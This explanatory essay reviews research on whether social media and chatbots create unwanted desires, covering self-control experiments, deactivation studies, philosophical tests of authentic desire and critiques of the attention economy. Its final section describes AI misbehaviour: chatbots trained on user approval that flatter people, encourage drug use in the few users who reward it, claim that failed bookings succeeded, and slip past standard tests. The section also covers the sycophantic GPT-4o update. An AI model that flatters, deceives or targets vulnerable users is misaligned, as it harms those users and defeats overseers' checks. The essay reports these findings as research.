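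The limits measured self-control, and they cut use of social media, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% of those who could set them still had limits that constrained their use in the final weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting feature for three weeks.

To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They spent 56 fewer minutes a day on the apps, a drop of 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still spent 19 fewer minutes a day than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 fewer.

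Allcott and colleagues then used both results in an economic model to estimate that, without self-control problems, people would use these apps 48 minutes less a day, or 31% less. This is more than double the 22-minute effect of the limits because habit compounds the problem, with an unplanned half hour tonight making another more likely tomorrow. The experiment measured the 22 minutes directly, but the 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price.

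This experiment is the best evidence so far that people use these products on impulse, against their own judgment. It combines what people said they wanted, what they chose in advance and what they did once they had a way to stick to those choices. But it doesn't show how much of the problem the companies caused. People also overeat and watch too much television, and the experiment didn't change any feature of the apps.

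A later review of the evidence, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), suggests how to tell an addictive feature from one that is merely engaging. Both increase use, but users choosing in advance would prefer not to have the addictive one. By that test, Netflix's autoplay was addictive for about a third of the people who tried going without it, since they planned to leave it off. The economists say more research of this kind would be useful in lawsuits and policymaking.

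The result on habit is weaker evidence of altered preferences. Use increased the desire for more use, and the effect lasted at least six weeks. But a habit may come from learning to enjoy something, and the experiment doesn't show that companies chose their designs because those designs form habits.

Participants also varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

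People who overuse a product may still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems on social media cost Americans about $20 billion a year, or $80 per user. They put the total net benefit to American users at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion for each platform. Kleinberg and colleagues' model also allows for this. In the example above, if 31% of the items in a session were unwanted, the user would still gain 2.75, a little over half of what the same content would be worth without the compulsion.

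Other economists have found that people sometimes accept limits on themselves because they are confused or want to please the researcher. That is less likely here, because participants kept their limits for 12 weeks, and those who used them most also tended to report more symptoms of addiction. A more serious problem is that Allcott and colleagues used their surveys to walk participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideals. They expect that offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

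The participants were also volunteers, and their average age was 34. When the researchers adjusted the sample to look more like the country, the estimated effect of self-control problems grew. The study took place in 2020, before most of the growth in short videos, so today's figure could well be higher.

### What happens when people leave?

Researchers have also paid people to leave a platform and then asked how they felt. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) describes an experiment by Allcott and colleagues that began with 2,743 Facebook users. The median user wanted $100 to leave for four weeks. The researchers paid a random half of those who would accept less than $102 to leave. Those who were paid became slightly happier, less anxious, less depressed and more satisfied with their lives.

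The researchers then asked participants how much money they would want to stay off Facebook for another month, and the median was still about $86. Sunstein finds it puzzling that people who had just had a better month would want so much money to repeat it. They may have started from their earlier answer and adjusted it only a little, or the improvement may have been too small to notice. They may also care about things other than their mood. The people who left Facebook knew less about politics at the end than those who stayed, and some may have missed their friends. If so, the price they asked reflects something they wanted that their happiness scores don't fully measure.

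The largest experiment of this kind took place before the 2020 US election, in the same collaboration with Meta that tested changes to people's feeds. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Since everyone left for at least a week, both groups knew they were in a study about leaving.

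People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. That is about enough to move a person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile, and less than a quarter of the effect of a typical psychological intervention. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes. Leaving Facebook appeared to benefit mainly people over 35, and leaving Instagram mainly women under 25, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance.

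Phone records showed that most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps rather than to going outside or seeing friends. The experiment therefore compares each platform with other apps, and it may be weak evidence about the effects of less screen time. It also included only people who would leave a platform for $25 a week, and it took place during an unusually tense period in American politics.

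Reviews that combine many smaller experiments disagree about whether cutting back on social media improves well-being. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. Longer breaks did not help more than short ones, according to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*. In contrast, *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* reaches the conclusion in its title, and cites an earlier review in which depression fell in five of seven trials.

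The size of the trials probably explains some of the disagreement. *The effects of social media restriction* (2025) covers 32 articles with 5,544 participants, or about 170 per article. A trial that size can reliably detect only effects several times larger than those in the Facebook and Instagram study. Most of the research also comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) reports pilots with 894 people in three countries and describes plans for a larger experiment.

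The best current estimate is that leaving one platform for a few weeks slightly improves the average adult's mood. This is consistent with people overusing a product they also value. It is weak evidence that social media is a substitute that leaves an underlying need unmet, because people who leave Instagram may switch to another substitute, such as TikTok.

### Staying because everyone else does

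Felton (2026) points out that published trials typically study people who quit a platform while their friends stay on it, whereas critics are concerned with what happened when American teenagers joined social media en masse. If the harm comes from everyone being on the platform, quitting alone may not relieve it and could even make a person lonelier.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would want to be paid, or would pay, to spend four weeks off TikTok or Instagram under different conditions, including one in which everyone left. The students knew the researchers might hold them to their answers, so exaggerating could cost them money.

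| Who leaves for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | wants to receive $55 | wants to receive $47 |
| The student, after the researchers have also asked other participants to leave for money | wants to receive $39 | wants to receive $37 |
| All participants at the student's university | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Economists usually take the amounts in the first row as the value of a platform to its users. By that measure, both platforms do students a lot of good. But 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Sunstein compares this to a party you would pay to attend if it were happening but would be relieved to see canceled.

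Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, add that students who did not use the platforms would pay even more, on average, for everyone to leave. They also asked users who wished a platform did not exist why they stayed. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users.

To check that students weren't just expressing a dislike of technology companies, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. On average, students wanted to keep their map apps even when everyone else would lose them too. Only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

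Bursztyn and colleagues stress that this trap does not depend on poor self-control. A student who stays on Instagram because her friends are there may be making a sensible choice, and a lock on her phone would not help. The result is better evidence for a created want, in Galbraith's passive form, where people want something because they see others have it. It also counters Hayek's example of novels, because few readers would pay to make novels disappear.

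Companies have a reason to deepen the trap because, as Bursztyn and colleagues point out, they can win customers by making life worse for people who don't have their products. For example, iPhones show messages from Android phones in green instead of blue, which marks out people who don't own an iPhone.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the overall pattern because they depend on how the question was asked. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, far fewer than the 60% who would have paid for everyone to leave. For Instagram, 57% said they would prefer a world without it, while 46% would have paid. Still, students who said they would prefer such a world also tended to offer more money, so the two measures capture some of the same feeling.

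Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance that the mass departure would happen at about 45%. Their doubt probably didn't create the result, since those who thought the departure more likely wanted it more. But people might like a month-long break together as a kind of holiday, even if they wouldn't want the platform to disappear for good.

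### Asking users about individual posts

The studies discussed so far concern whole platforms. To find out whether a ranking algorithm shows people the posts they want, researchers have to ask them about individual posts. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this on Twitter in February 2023 for the audit *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Each user then saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel.

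Overall, users liked the tweets the algorithm picked slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it picked less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it picked were also much angrier and made readers feel angrier. Across all topics, the tweets it picked showed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents.

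Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. If people spend more time on the algorithmic feed but rate it almost the same as the feed without the algorithm, some of the extra time probably comes from impulse. This evidence is indirect because Milli and colleagues did not measure how long anyone spent on each tweet. Their participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a row may have tired them.

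A smaller study found a similar mismatch for news. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24, who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers then interviewed 20 of them and asked each to build a feed for an imaginary person. These feeds were of higher quality than one designed for engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying.

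This study can't show how common the mismatch is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately left out people who didn't have it. The study used an imaginary person so that participants would feel less pressure to make themselves look good, but people may choose better news for a stranger than they would want for themselves.

### Can we trust what people say they want?

Some of the evidence is hard to square with the skeptical view that people say they want more serious news or less Instagram only because it sounds responsible. Participants in the time-limit experiment gave up money to keep their limits, and the students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok knew they might have to pay for it. The Twitter users' answers weren't especially virtuous either. When Milli and colleagues made a feed from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see, it was less angry overall than the algorithm's feed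 and contained less hostility toward the user's own side. But it had about as much hostility toward the other side, and fewer tweets from people on that side. People who were trying to look good would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents too. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so a larger selection might have given a different result.

The amounts of money people would give up to limit their use suggest that for most of them the regret is real but mild. Participants in the time-limit experiment would give up $4.20 for three weeks of a feature that cut their use by about 22 minutes a day. That is nearly eight hours in total, or about 55 cents per hour avoided. People who felt that an app was seriously harming their lives would presumably pay more.

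Surveys about the value of a whole platform are even harder to interpret. In a national survey by Sunstein, the median Facebook user would pay only $5 a month to use the site but would want $99 a month to give it up. People usually ask about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, but here they asked for about twenty times as much. Sunstein suspects that some low answers are a protest against paying for something that has always been free. Others may come from people who keep using Facebook but consider it a waste of time.

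High valuations may also be misleading. Researchers often estimate a platform's benefit over a year by taking the amount people would want to be paid to give it up for a month and multiplying by twelve. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) warns that this may overestimate the benefit, because people who have been away for a month tend to value the next month of access less.

Someone can also value a platform highly and still regret much of the time they spend on it. A woman might want $99 to give up Facebook for a month because she spends ten minutes a day there keeping up with her cousins, but she may get almost nothing from the other forty minutes. In the time-limit experiment, people gave up more than a third of their use for $2.50 an hour, so those hours were apparently not worth much to them. We therefore learn little from the value of the whole platform about the value of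 the last half hour of the evening, which is the part engagement optimization tries to extend.

Another reason for doubt is that people rarely use the tools they already have. *Compass* (2026) notes that only a small fraction of users build their own feed on platforms that let them, and few people use the time limits on their phones. They may not want anything different, but building a feed takes work, and companies often bury time limits in a menu. When Allcott and colleagues showed people the time limits and helped them choose, 89% set them.

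## Who may say that a desire is not the user's own?

Most of the evidence that people use apps against their own judgment comes from the users themselves, who set limits, name prices and rate posts. A critic who relies on this evidence is only repeating what users already say. Some critics go further and say that a desire may not be the user's own even when the user is perfectly happy with it. Long before there were apps, philosophers were arguing about whether anyone is in a position to make that claim.

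### Marcuse's true and false needs

In *One-Dimensional Man*, the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1964) called needs false if they are "superimposed upon the individual by particular social interests in his repression" and keep toil, misery and injustice going. By this definition, most people's needs to relax, have fun and buy what they see advertised were false. He thought only the needs for food, clothing and housing had an unqualified claim to be met. Marcuse granted that satisfying a false need can feel very good, but he called the result "euphoria in unhappiness" because it keeps people from seeing what is wrong with their society. He objected to the wants themselves, whereas Galbraith had objected only to the cycle in which production creates wants.

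Marcuse also considered who decides which needs are true and which are false. He answered that individuals must decide for themselves, but only "in the last analysis", once they are free to give their own answer. While others indoctrinate and manipulate them, their answer does not count as theirs. He thought no tribunal could justly decide for them either. This leaves nobody with the authority to sort true needs from false ones in the meantime, yet Marcuse did so himself.

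Suppose Ruth scrolls through short videos for two hours every night. Marcuse's verdict stands whether she says she hates the habit or loves it, because loving it would only show how thoroughly society has formed her. Marcuse accepted this consequence. When people reproduce such needs spontaneously, he wrote, it "only testifies to the efficacy of the controls." He also rejected the objection that critics overrate the media's power to indoctrinate, because he thought the conditioning began long before radio and television. The experiments in which changing a feed barely changed people's opinions would therefore not have troubled him.

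A claim that nothing could refute may still be true. Indoctrination does happen, and an indoctrinated person's contentment is poor evidence of anything. Marcuse also judged societies by a standard that did not depend on people's opinions, which was whether they meet everyone's vital needs and reduce toil and poverty. That standard is little help in deciding whether Ruth should go to bed earlier. To make the charge testable, a critic would have to say beforehand when Ruth's answer would count, perhaps after a month away from the app with enough sleep and company, and then accept whatever she said.

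### Four tests of Ruth's desire

Later philosophers tried to state such conditions more exactly. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how they want to be moved by their desires. He described two drug addicts with the same craving. One wishes that the craving did not move him to act, while the other is glad that it does. Only the second takes the drug wholeheartedly. On this view, Ruth's desire for videos is her own if she is glad to be moved by it, however it began, but it is not fully hers if she wishes every night that she preferred to read. This test fits the second sense of manufactured desire, in which impulse conflicts with judgment. People who choose to limit their own use provide evidence of that conflict.

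John Christman thought the history of a desire mattered too, since a hypnotist could presumably make someone content with anything. In his 1991 account, a desire is a person's own if they would not have resisted its development had they been paying attention. Their judgment must be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and made with their ability to reflect unimpaired. In his later work, the test is whether they would feel alienated from the desire once they understood where it came from. To apply this test to Ruth, someone would have to tell her that software tried many videos on people like her and kept showing the ones that stopped them from leaving. She might be disgusted, or she might say that a good DJ does much the same.

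Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, in which a person unconsciously thinks less of whatever they can't have. He distinguished it from deliberately learning to like what is available. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the missing option comes back. Suppose Ruth used to sing in a choir on weeknights, but after it closed she came to find singing tedious and videos much more fun. If the choir reopens and she rejoins at once, her preference for videos was probably adaptive, but if she goes back for a month and still prefers the videos, it probably wasn't.

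Elster's test does not cover everyone who lacks options. The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok could not make that happen, but they kept wanting it, unlike the fox, who stopped wanting the grapes he could not reach.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, examine the influence on a person rather than the resulting desire. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes acceptable alternatives.

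Susser and colleagues give the example of a psychiatrist's advertisement. Giving contact details to visitors on a health website is unobjectionable, but it is manipulative to show the ad only to people suspected of being depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. By the same reasoning, a company manipulates Ruth if it works out when she is lonely and sends her notifications at those moments without her knowledge. Infinite scroll is a harder case because anyone can see that the page has no end, though Susser and colleagues point out that people stop noticing an interface once they are used to it.

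The definition is also hard to apply to ranking software, because it requires intention, and an A/B test can favor a feature that exploits loneliness without anyone intending it. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as careless influence. In their view, a person manipulates others by influencing them without caring whether they are given good reasons to act, even if nothing is hidden. A company that adopts whatever lengthens sessions, without asking why it does, would usually meet that definition.

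### Where the tests disagree

In each version of the case below, Ruth is glad that she wants to scroll, so her desire passes Frankfurt's test. The other three tests give different results.

| What is true of Ruth | Would she reject the desire's history? | Did it form because an option was missing? | Did the company manipulate her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company secretly timed notifications to her lonely moments, and she would be appalled to find out | Yes | No | Yes |
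| The company did the same, but she would not mind | No | No | Yes |
| The company hid nothing, but she lost interest in singing when her choir closed and would rejoin if it reopened | No | Yes | No |

In the second version, the company did something objectionable, but Ruth still has a desire she can call her own. In the third, her life became narrower through no fault of the company. In another version, Ruth hates her habit, although the app's makers explained everything to her and the choir still meets around the corner. Her desire fails Frankfurt's test, but nobody manipulated her. A critic who says that Ruth's desire "isn't really hers" could mean any of these things, and they call for different remedies.

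The first three tests also depend on Ruth's own judgment, but if two years of videos gave her the desire, they may also have led her to approve of it. Asking whether she approves of her approval raises the same problem again, and there is no obvious place to stop. Frankfurt replied that people can stop when they identify with a desire decisively, or, as he later put it, when they are satisfied with it and have no wish to change. But someone a company has manipulated skillfully might also be satisfied. Christman tried to stop the regress by requiring that nothing impair the person's reflection. We then need a way to tell the influences that impair reflection from those that educate it, which is roughly what Galbraith and Hayek disagreed about.

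Probably no test can show that a desire is entirely someone's own, because everyone judges their desires using values they got from other people. Researchers can more easily test whether using an app sustains people's approval of it, by asking them before and after a break. After four weeks off Facebook, people still wanted nearly as much money to stay off for another month as they had wanted at the start, which suggests that most of the value they placed on it did not depend on recent use.

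### When a number replaces a goal

Some desires could pass all four tests and still seem like a loss. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) describes a couple who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, on a long European vacation with a friend. They would not go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they canceled dinners when they had not reached their daily step goal. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

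Nguyen defines value capture as a process in which someone whose values are rich or still half-formed enters a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, often a number. Then "the simplified version takes over," as Nguyen says in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), and comes to dominate the person's decisions. For example, someone might join Twitter to meet people and have fun, and end up caring more about likes and followers.

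None of this has to be secret or unwelcome. People buy Fitbits because they expect the numbers to motivate them. Nguyen also does not object to getting values from others. A friend taught Nguyen to hear what was thrilling in jazz, and Nguyen's own tastes developed from there. But people cannot adjust a number to suit themselves when it has to mean the same thing for millions of others. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, the usual goal of moving up the difficulty scale brought only exhaustion and dread. Climbing became a joy when Nguyen instead looked for elegant climbs and did them delicately. A follower count does not allow that kind of adjustment. This gives critics a better answer to Hayek than Galbraith had, because they can point to a fault in the desire other than its having come from someone else.

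Nguyen originally argued that value capture violates autonomy, but dropped that argument because it could not withstand criticisms of idealized pictures of autonomy by philosophers, especially feminists. The published argument is that people who can adjust their values in light of experience will probably end up with values that suit them better. Nguyen grants that capture can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks, since working out one's own values is slow and often painful. Using a number as a tool is also fine as long as people check now and then that it still serves their purpose.

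Value capture would be a kind of altered preference, the third sense of manufactured desire, but we don't know how common it is on social media. In the experiment on likes, people posted sooner when they got more of them, but this does not show that they had come to value likes for their own sake. Nguyen's best evidence comes from American law schools. Two sociologists found that after a magazine began to rank the schools, most applicants seemed to care about the rank itself rather than what kind of lawyer they wanted to become.

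Nguyen adds that groups can be captured too, like newspapers that chase clicks at the expense of their own sense of what is news. Facebook looks like another example. It tried to promote "meaningful" interactions, which its engineers turned into points for comments and reshares.

### The case against overruling people

Ruth knows things about her evenings that philosophers don't. She may be a nurse who makes difficult decisions all day and wants two hours in which nothing matters. Critics also tend to find false needs in pleasures they do not share. Marcuse said people "find their soul" in hi-fi sets and kitchen equipment, among other things, but it is hard to see now why a love of records or cooking should count as a false need.

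Behavioral economists would leave Ruth's wants alone and correct only her mistakes, by working out what she would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this approach is less modest than it seems, because it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell and assumes that the agent's preferences are the real ones. These economists take the inner agent's rationality for granted and never describe its psychology.

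Infante and colleagues discuss an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who had been given the mug, wanted $7.12 to sell it back. The two valuations are inconsistent, but nothing shows which one is the mistake. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for the following week. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose late in the afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungry. Better reasoning would not tell them whether to have the apple or the Mars bar, because even a perfect reasoner finds a Mars bar more appealing when hungry.

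The argument also applies to reflective preferences. At noon Ruth wants to be asleep by eleven, and at eleven she wants another video. An economist who calls the first preference the true one has taken sides. Asking Ruth how satisfied she is may not help either. Infante and colleagues cite evidence that people give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about, so the Moment survey, which showed people their screen time first, may have produced some of the regret it recorded. They accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing, but watching one more video is seldom that kind of mistake.

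Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that economists can correct preferences without imagining an inner agent. They can appeal to structural rationality, which is roughly whether someone's attitudes fit together. If Ruth intends to be asleep by eleven, believes that opening the app will prevent it, and opens the app anyway, she is being inconsistent. But she could resolve the conflict by closing the app or by giving up the bedtime, and consistency alone doesn't favor either.

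Ruth can settle the matter herself by putting a lock on her phone. Nobody else has overruled her, and she can remove the lock next week. This is the best reply to the charge of paternalism, and it covers most of what the "time well spent" movement asked for. A skeptic might still ask why what Ruth wants at noon should limit what she can do at eleven at night. Part of the answer is that a company that earns more when she stays has designed what she sees at eleven, whereas no one in the mug experiment stood to profit from how the question was put. If she wants the videos only while the app is open, and would rather have the sleep the rest of the time, it is reasonable to give less weight to what she wants in the one setting the company controls. This argument doesn't assume that Ruth has a true self, and it doesn't justify overruling her if she is content all day.

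### What a company can do wrong to a contented user

Such a critic can still object to what the company did. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people by interfering with how they make decisions, even if it benefits them on balance or leads them toward goals they chose themselves. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappears. That person would be glad, but might also be confused and want to know what had happened. The harm can sometimes be justified, for example to save a life. By this argument, even a well-meaning company that secretly steered Ruth toward an early bedtime would owe her an explanation.

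The business ethicists Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez make the stronger accusation that social media companies exploit their users by addicting them. Following the philosopher Allen Wood, they define exploiting someone as taking advantage of a vulnerability for one's own ends. That is not always wrong, since a basketball player may exploit a defender's lapse in attention, but it becomes wrong when it also shows disrespect.

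Bhargava and Velasquez argue that users are vulnerable because addiction produces cravings and because hardly anyone can avoid the internet. A recovering gambler can stay out of casinos, but someone who has given up social media still needs a computer for work, and using it may bring the craving back. Unlike cigarettes, which do not change to suit each smoker, a feed uses data from a user's own behavior to become harder for that user to leave. Bhargava and Velasquez consider this disrespectful, and a worse insult than paternalism, because paternalists at least care what is good for people, even if they imply that people don't know what that is.

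They also answer the objection that the benefits of social media outweigh the harm. People could keep in touch with their friends just as well without streaks or infinite scroll, so the benefits do not justify those features. This argument is persuasive for streaks, but less so for recommendations, which are often both the most useful part of a product and the part that keeps people using it.

The weak point is the premise about addiction. In the surveys that Bhargava and Velasquez cite, the share of social media users who are addicted ranges from 8.6% to 59%, depending on country and questionnaire, and the highest figure comes from people's descriptions of themselves. In the more recent survey of American adults on Instagram, only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk. If the true share is that small, the argument covers far fewer people than Bhargava and Velasquez suggest, though the company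 may still be wronging those few. The point about insult is harder to limit in this way. Software that learned from Ruth's behavior to find her better choral music would use her data in much the same way, so the insult must lie in the company's purpose.

Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, judge the market as a whole by four criteria from the philosopher Debra Satz. A market can be noxious because it does extreme harm to individuals, because it damages society, because the people in it cannot choose well, or because it exploits needs too urgent for them to bargain over. A market that does badly enough on any one of these is noxious, and they conclude that the attention economy does badly on all four.

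Their evidence on the first two criteria looks weaker now than it did in 2020. They relied heavily on the link between teenagers' screen use and unhappiness, and on the claim that new media polarize people. Later experiments found that adults benefited only slightly from leaving a platform and that changing a feed had little effect on polarization, though they left the question about teenagers open. For the third criterion, they rely mainly on Eyal's account of how to hook users and on an admission by Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, that its creators knowingly exploited a weakness in human psychology. Both are better evidence of what designers intended than of how far they succeeded.

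The fourth criterion suits the attention economy better. Castro and Pham point out that many people need these platforms to do business or to hear about weddings and parties, so they cannot simply refuse the terms. The students who stayed on Instagram for fear of missing out were in a similar position, and their complaint doesn't depend on their desires being inauthentic. The standard example of this kind of vulnerability is the poverty that drives people into sweatshops. Missing a party is less serious than that, but losing touch with clients may not be.

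Castro and Pham want a remedy that treats users as agents, modeled on cigarette warnings. In 1965 the United States required warning labels on cigarettes instead of banning them, and the share of Americans who knew that smoking causes heart disease rose from 41% in 1954 to 91% in 2013. They suggest that apps might carry an unskippable warning about excessive screen time, or that the industry could set up a board to rate apps by risk, like its existing board for video games. These measures avoid paternalism but may not achieve much alone. The history of tobacco control that Castro and Pham quote also credits higher taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free rules. A badly worded warning might even do harm, since Instagram users who were led to think of their use as an addiction felt less able to control it.

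## Do the charges apply to general-purpose chatbots?

Critics developed these charges in response to feeds, which select from content made by other people. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini writes a new response to each request, which changes both what a company can optimize and what it gains by keeping people on the product.

| | Social media feed | General-purpose chatbot |
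|---|---|---|
| What the company optimizes | The order of existing posts, mainly by predicted engagement | The content and tone of new text, by several scores that may include users' approval |
| Who pays | Mostly advertisers | Subscribers and businesses, and at some companies advertisers |
| Natural stopping point | None | The end of each answer |
| Does the user state a goal? | Rarely | Usually |
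| Cost of serving a little more | Close to nothing | Some computing for every message |

The most important difference is probably that chatbot users type what they want, whereas a company running a feed has to guess why someone opened it. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of OpenAI's study of its own users, puts practical guidance at 28.3% of requests, writing at 28.1% and seeking information at 21.3%. A company can check an answer against the user's request, which it can't do with a feed. But about 73% of messages by July 2025 probably had nothing to do with work, up from roughly 50% a year earlier, and personal requests can be ambiguous. Someone who asks whether they were right to shout at their brother may want an honest opinion or may want to hear "yes".

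An answer also ends, and nothing more appears until the user types again. Designers can weaken this stopping point by having the chatbot finish with an offer to do more. In Fogg's terms, the offer is a prompt, and typing "yes" takes almost no ability. An experiment like the one on Netflix's autoplay would measure how much these offers lengthen conversations by switching them off for half the users.

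The cost of computing gives chatbot companies that charge a flat fee a reason to keep conversations short. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent to answer (both the cost and the usage figures here are invented). Someone who sends 20 messages a day costs $6 a month, which leaves $14. Someone who sends 100 a day costs $30, so the company loses $10 and gains nothing directly from the extra 80 messages. Its ideal customer asks a few questions every day and never cancels, so it has a strong reason to want people back tomorrow but little reason to want long sessions.

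### How training on approval can reward flattery

After a language model has learned to predict text and to imitate good answers, companies usually improve it with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. A simple version would be:

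score = quality + *w* × chance of a thumbs-up

Suppose a user asks whether he should put his savings into a café. A frank answer has a quality of 0.8 and earns a thumbs-up 60% of the time, while a flattering answer has a quality of 0.6 and earns one 90% of the time. Each answer's score is its quality plus *w* times its thumbs-up rate. If *w* is 0.5, the frank answer scores higher, 1.10 to 1.05. If *w* is 1, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.4. In that case, training makes flattery more common in similar conversations, although nobody decided that the chatbot should flatter people. Researchers call this sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

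Carroll and Dragan, who had simulated recommendation systems that shift people's preferences, went on to study how a chatbot might behave when trained to win users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues took a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely and trained it further on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and rated it well if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error message that the user could not see. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use and the booking chatbot was claiming that failed bookings had gone through.

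Few real people would reward a therapist for such advice, so the researchers also made 98% of the therapy users reward good advice and 2% reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart from descriptions of their character, and behaved badly only with the 2%. To see why, suppose the 98% approve of frank answers 80% of the time and flattering ones 40% of the time, while the 2% approve of frank answers 20% of the time and flattering ones 90%.

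| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Flatters everyone | 41.0% |
| Is frank with everyone | 78.8% |
| Is frank with the 98% and flatters the 2% | 80.2% |

Average approval rises by only 1.4 percentage points from the second row to the third, but training can find gains of that size. Anyone who checks a few random conversations will probably see nothing wrong. Marcus Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change too.

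The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful therapy advice, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. When a second model filtered out bad conversations, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its bookings but began talking people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

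The users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers chose what those users would reward. The experiment shows what training can find if some people give such ratings, but not how many people do. It also provides little evidence about slow changes in what people want. When the researchers tried to reward the model for results up to ten steps ahead, training became unstable, and harmful behavior did not increase much compared with one or two steps.

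Some evidence from real people appeared at about the same time. Wen and colleagues (2024), cited by Marcus Williams and colleagues, found that training on human approval could lead models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. In April 2025, OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT's own users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), reports that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to count visits. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

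That month, engineers made many new versions of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and tested the best few on some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known inside OpenAI as HH, and according to four employees, they were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised people extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on April 25.

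Users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about a day.

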